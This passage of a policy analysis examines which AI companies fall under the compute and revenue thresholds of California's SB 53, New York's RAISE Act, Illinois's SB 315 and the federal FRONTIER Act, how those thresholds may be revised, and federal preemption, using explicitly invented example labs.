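Affiliates' revenue matters only if a company is itself a frontier developer. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, probably isn't one, so the revenue of its owner, xAI, is irrelevant. xAI bought Cursor in 2026 for $60 billion. Cursor had built its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. Under the more convincing reading of the statutes, only Cursor's own training counts toward its total. Even if Moonshot's compute also counted, and Cursor had added ten times as much as Moonshot used, the total would be about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

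Cursor would enter the upper tier as soon as it began a training run of its own that it intended to take past 10^26 operations. Such a run is quite plausible, since Cursor can use SpaceX's data centres.

If Moonshot trained a frontier model in a year when its own revenue was below the threshold, its tier could depend on whether Alibaba controlled it. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of Moonshot, though later investors have probably reduced that share. A 36% stake could be enough for control under the arms-export rule but wouldn't settle the question under the SEC's definition.

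### Is anyone in the lower tier?

At current computing prices, a company in the lower tier is likely to be a lab funded mainly by investors. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that July, and Reflection AI, which plans to publish its models' weights, raised $2 billion in October. Any of the three could have paid for a frontier training run, but it is not publicly known whether any of them has started one.

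The laws do little to reveal which companies are in the lower tier, because a lower-tier company has to publish only a transparency report, and only once it deploys a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence had released no product by the end of 2025, so it could have trained a frontier model without any public sign. Even a published report wouldn't prove that a company is in the lower tier, because a company below the threshold could publish the same items voluntarily.

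The lower tier may also be nearly empty because labs that sell their models tend to pass the revenue threshold before the compute threshold. Z.ai reached a revenue run rate of $1.6 billion when its latest model with a compute estimate was at 4% of the compute threshold. DeepSeek's revenue run rate was near $500 million when its model was at 10%. To be in the lower tier, a company has to train a very large model before it has many customers.

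### How the count has changed since 2025

In the summer of 2025, when the draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet both tests. Both still met them after the threshold was raised to $500 million.

The evidence is still most direct for those two under the same strict standard, a public estimate above 10^26 operations. Accepting a published framework or enormous computing capacity as evidence adds Anthropic, Google and Meta, for a total of five. Epoch AI tracks the computing use of the same five companies as the leading developers. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba could bring the total to nine. Most of the increase from two to nine is based on inference, because developers now disclose less about their largest models than they once did.

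The number of frontier models will probably grow much faster than the number of companies developing them, because many of the models will come from the same few developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

### How far the laws reach foreign labs

Neither law exempts foreign companies. The RAISE Act requires a connection to New York, which a lab in Hangzhou or Paris would have if it sold access to a frontier model in the state. SB 53 has no such requirement, but California courts generally presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. A lab with Californian customers would have trouble arguing that all its conduct took place outside California.

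How the laws apply to open models is less clear. Suppose a Chinese lab publishes a frontier model's weights on an American website, and a hospital in Buffalo downloads the model and runs it on its own computers. The hospital operates the model in New York, but it isn't a developer and has no duties under the laws. The lab has made the model available to the hospital, which the laws define as deployment. The state would probably argue that this deployment took place in New York, and the lab would answer that it had acted only in China.

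A state also has to be able to sue the lab and collect. An American court usually needs evidence that a foreign company has deliberately done business in the state. Paying customers there are good evidence, while a free download is much weaker. Huxiu reports that MiniMax earns about 61% of its revenue outside China and Z.ai about 40%, and that Moonshot earns more abroad than at home. The figures don't separate the United States from other foreign markets, but they suggest these labs would have something to lose by ignoring an American court.

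A judgment may be easiest to enforce against Moonshot. According to Zhang, it was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from offering Kimi K3 on their cloud services. If Moonshot refused to pay a judgment won by California or New York, the state could try to collect from the money those American companies owed Moonshot. The state would have nothing to seize from a lab that gave its weights away and took no revenue from the United States.

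For now the question is theoretical, because no foreign lab is known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 and Qwen3-Max exceed Europe's lower threshold of 10^25, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls 3% short of it.

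## How the thresholds can be changed

Both statutes specify the figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million, so changing either figure in a state requires a new act of its legislature. Each state has an agency that can recommend changes. Congress could override both laws, and several federal proposals would do so.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must recommend whether and how to update them so that:

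- "frontier model" covers foundation models at the frontier of AI development;
- "frontier developer" covers developers of those models "who are themselves at the frontier";
- "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced frontier developers.

The department submits its reports to the Legislature, which does not have to act on them. An early draft let the Attorney General redefine who was covered, but lawmakers removed that power. If the Legislature passed a bill in 2027 based on the first report, the new thresholds would probably apply from 2028.

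The department has invited public comment on the definitions, so the first review has begun. It's unclear whether the department has drafted recommendations.

The definition of a frontier developer fits its stated goal worst. A company that trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and only small ones afterwards will still count as a frontier developer in 2035, when it will probably no longer be at the frontier. The department could, for example, recommend counting only models from the past three years.

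The review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. The Hugging Face hack exposed a gap in that definition, but the department has no specific instruction to look at it.

### What the department must consider

The California Legislature gave the department five things to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
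- whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that it will be covered;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether people outside the company can check.

If a federal law or regulation defines one of these terms, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It only has to consider international thresholds, such as the EU's 10^25 operations.

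The last three considerations give mixed results for the current tests.

| | Compute test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance? | Usually, because the developer plans the size of the run | From 1 January for that year, but not for a release planned for the next |
| Simple? | Yes for one model trained from scratch; no for merged models or models built on someone else's | Yes for a company with no affiliates; no if an investor might control it |
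| Can outsiders check? | Only when the figure is far from the line | Yes for most listed companies; rarely for private ones |

A lab that starts a training run in November 2026 and plans to release the model in March 2027 can't be sure in November which transparency report it will have to publish, because that depends on its revenue for all of 2026. California could solve this by basing the tiers on revenue from the year before last. But Tarnbrook, the invented lab whose revenue reached $900 million in 2026, would then stay in the lower tier until 2028 instead of 2027. Giving companies a few months to comply after they enter the upper tier would be a better fix, though it would change the duties rather than the definition.

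The department could recommend that "control" mean owning more than half of a company's votes. This definition would be simple to apply, but it would exclude Pellmore, the cloud company that could appoint most of a lab's directors despite owning only 30% of the lab.

External checking is the weakest point of both tests, and new definitions alone would do little to improve it. The simplest improvement would be to require each frontier developer to state its tier and approximate training compute in its transparency report. This would be a new duty outside the department's three definitions, but the Legislature could add it.

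The considerations favour the existing tests over a test of a model's capabilities. A developer can't know how a model will score on a hacking test before training it, so a capability threshold would not meet the requirement for early notice.

### Why 10^26 operations covers more companies over time

At the H100 rental price in October 2026, 10^26 operations cost about $192 million. As computing gets cheaper, companies with smaller budgets can exceed that threshold.

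Wexcombe is an invented lab that spends $30 million on its largest training run in 2026 and earns $40 million in revenue. Suppose both figures double every year and the price of computing halves every two years.

| Year | Spending on largest run | Price of 10^26 operations | Size of run | Revenue | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 million | $192 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | $40 million | Neither |
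| 2027 | $60 million | $136 million | 4.4 × 10^25 | $80 million | Neither |
| 2028 | $120 million | $96 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | $160 million | Lower |
| 2029 | $240 million | $68 million | 3.5 × 10^26 | $320 million | Lower |
| 2030 | $480 million | $48 million | 1.0 × 10^27 | $640 million | Lower |
| 2031 | $960 million | $34 million | 2.8 × 10^27 | $1.28 billion | Upper |

If prices stayed at the 2026 level, Wexcombe would enter the lower tier in 2029, a year later.

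By 2028 Wexcombe would probably be well behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Even if the largest training runs only doubled in size each year after that, they would reach about 3.7 × 10^27 operations by mid-2028, nearly 30 times the size of Wexcombe's. Epoch AI estimates that they have grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

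SB 53 was meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. The change isn't urgent, because Wexcombe's main new duty in 2028 is to publish seven basic facts about its model.

One argument against raising the compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute, as DeepSeek did when DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched Grok 4. If a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 can do more harm than one trained with the same amount in 2025, raising the threshold would exclude the more dangerous model from the law.

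The department's instructions favour raising the threshold, because they tell it to follow the frontier and don't mention how dangerous a model is. If the threshold were raised to 10^27, GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4 would all fall below it, by Epoch AI's estimates. A developer with no larger model would no longer need a framework, even though its models would be as capable as before. The Legislature did recognise in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk.

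A threshold could also adjust automatically. The law might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run, but a developer would then need to know its rivals' compute, which they seldom publish. A schedule in the statute, such as doubling the threshold every January, would be much easier to follow, but the threshold would be wrong if progress sped up or stalled.

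### Why $500 million covers more companies over time

AI companies' revenue is growing very fast, and Anthropic's rose about 13-fold in a year. A lab with $50 million in annual revenue that tripled its revenue every year would pass $500 million in the third year.

Inflation has the same effect, but much more slowly. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million in 2036 would buy what about $372 million buys in 2026. Unlike SB 1047, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act adjusts its threshold for inflation.

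Revenue growth is a weaker reason to change the law than cheaper computing. Wexcombe could cross the compute threshold without spending more, because prices fell. When it crosses the revenue threshold, it can more easily pay for a safety framework. Revenue growth would therefore add well-resourced developers to the upper tier, which is the group the tier is meant to cover.

### New York's annual report and rules

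New York's review starts a year later than California's and is much less specific. Under the amendment published by the New York State Assembly (2026), DIGIT, the office that administers the act, must produce a report every year from 1 January 2028, including "recommended updates to this article, if any". DIGIT can therefore propose changes to any part of the act, including the incident definition, which California's review leaves out. It can also propose no changes, and the act doesn't list any considerations for it to weigh.

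DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act, but it almost certainly can't use them to change the thresholds. The legislature chose the $500 million figure, and an agency's power to interpret vague terms such as "control" doesn't let it substitute another number.

DIGIT may be able to reduce the difference between the tiers, though. It can consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and the RAISE Act doesn't limit these to large frontier developers. If DIGIT required every frontier developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments, lower-tier developers would have one of the upper tier's most important duties without any change to the definition.

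The lab could argue that the legislature deliberately reserved that duty for large companies. That argument would be reasonable, but the lab might not need to sue, because the act's penalty for missing documents applies only to large frontier developers. A rule of this kind could not apply to a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, because the whole act applies only to frontier models.

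If only one state changes its thresholds, companies will lose the benefit of uniform thresholds. For example, if California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, SB 53 would no longer cover a lab whose largest model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, but the lab would still have duties under New York's RAISE Act.

### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. According to StateScoop, this is meant to close a potential gap for well-funded companies that haven't released public products.

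Covered companies would have to:

- report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated;
- report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours;
- have independent examiners, licensed by the state, evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.

DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including a model's deployment in New York.

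These powers make it more important that the bill covers the right companies. A spending test suits these powers better than a revenue test, because a lab with no customers can still automate its research. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the independent examiners were among the most important parts of the bill. He said outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face hack had only a few days and limited access to company information.

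Gounardes had introduced a narrower bill in May that would add third-party checks of whether developers comply with the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). Neither bill is likely to change anything soon, because New York's two-year legislative session runs until the end of 2026 and sponsors have to reintroduce unfinished bills in January.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. AEI groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law is probably aimed at the same companies, but it may not use the same compute and revenue figures, so a company that knows its tier in California would still need to check the Illinois definitions.

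The main addition in Illinois is an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. California's lawmakers removed a similar requirement from SB 53 in September 2025. If the audit applies only above a size threshold, companies have more reason to care which side of it they are on, because an audit costs far more than a one-page transparency report.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws. As of early December 2026, it had not preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so SB 53 was in force and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

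President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the state the order hit hardest, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

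In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's view that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection.

Three proposals in Congress followed:

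- **June.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described how long the override would last. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could cover the frontier laws of all three states.
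- **July.** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and it had gone no further by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).
- **September.** Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

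The dispute was still going on at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since the executive order. EPIC's argument is strong against an order from the president alone, but weaker against agencies, which can override state law if Congress has given them that power.

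SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and if a court strikes down one part, the rest can survive. Both states can let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict. In New York, a developer that does this must send DIGIT copies of its federal reports, according to Public.Law.

### The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act

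The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but has three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes as building on each other. The act's two money tests include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports, incident reports |
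| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, registration, yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed organisation |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending figures to move up a tier. Three invented companies from the discussion of California's revenue line illustrate the difference, assuming each company's revenue and AI research spending have stayed the same for three years.

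| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Upper tier under SB 53 | Covered by RAISE Act 2.0 | Large under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrel, a lab with no sales | None | $3.6 billion | No | Yes | No |
| Varden, a software company | $1.8 billion | $750 million | Yes | No | No |
| Brackwell, a supermarket chain | $150 billion | $900 million | Yes | No | No |

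None of the three would be large under the federal bill. Ostrel is the strangest case, since it spends more on AI than the other two combined and is excluded only because it has no revenue. A single $51 million contract would make it large. The sponsors may have wanted to exempt pure research labs, but the spending test alone would exempt any lab that spends less than $1 billion.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, handles timing better than the state laws. It tests a company's size on the first day of each month and gives a newly large developer at least 90 days to publish its framework. The penalty for breaking its transparency rules is up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that operated for 60 days without a framework could owe up to $60 million. Under SB 53, a court would have to decide how many violations to count.

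Its definition of an affiliate covers companies that control each other "through an intermediary" but, unlike the state laws, doesn't mention direct control. Corrow Group, the hotel company that owned its lab through a holding company, would count as the lab's affiliate. Read literally, the definition would exclude Corrow if it owned the lab directly, which can't be what the sponsors intended.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation. Before changing them, the official would have to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

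But the official could never lower a threshold. That limit works if the only problem is that cheap computing pushes harmless companies over a threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

States might not be able to fill that gap. The bill would prohibit them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The word "new" could be read to spare existing state laws, but Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in its summary as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at. Generally applicable laws would remain, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

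If Congress passed the federal thresholds without the override, California's Department of Technology would still have to align its recommendations with them where doing so fits SB 53's purposes. Ostrel makes a good argument that aligning them wouldn't fit those purposes, because a company that spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research is well-resourced by any ordinary meaning of the word.
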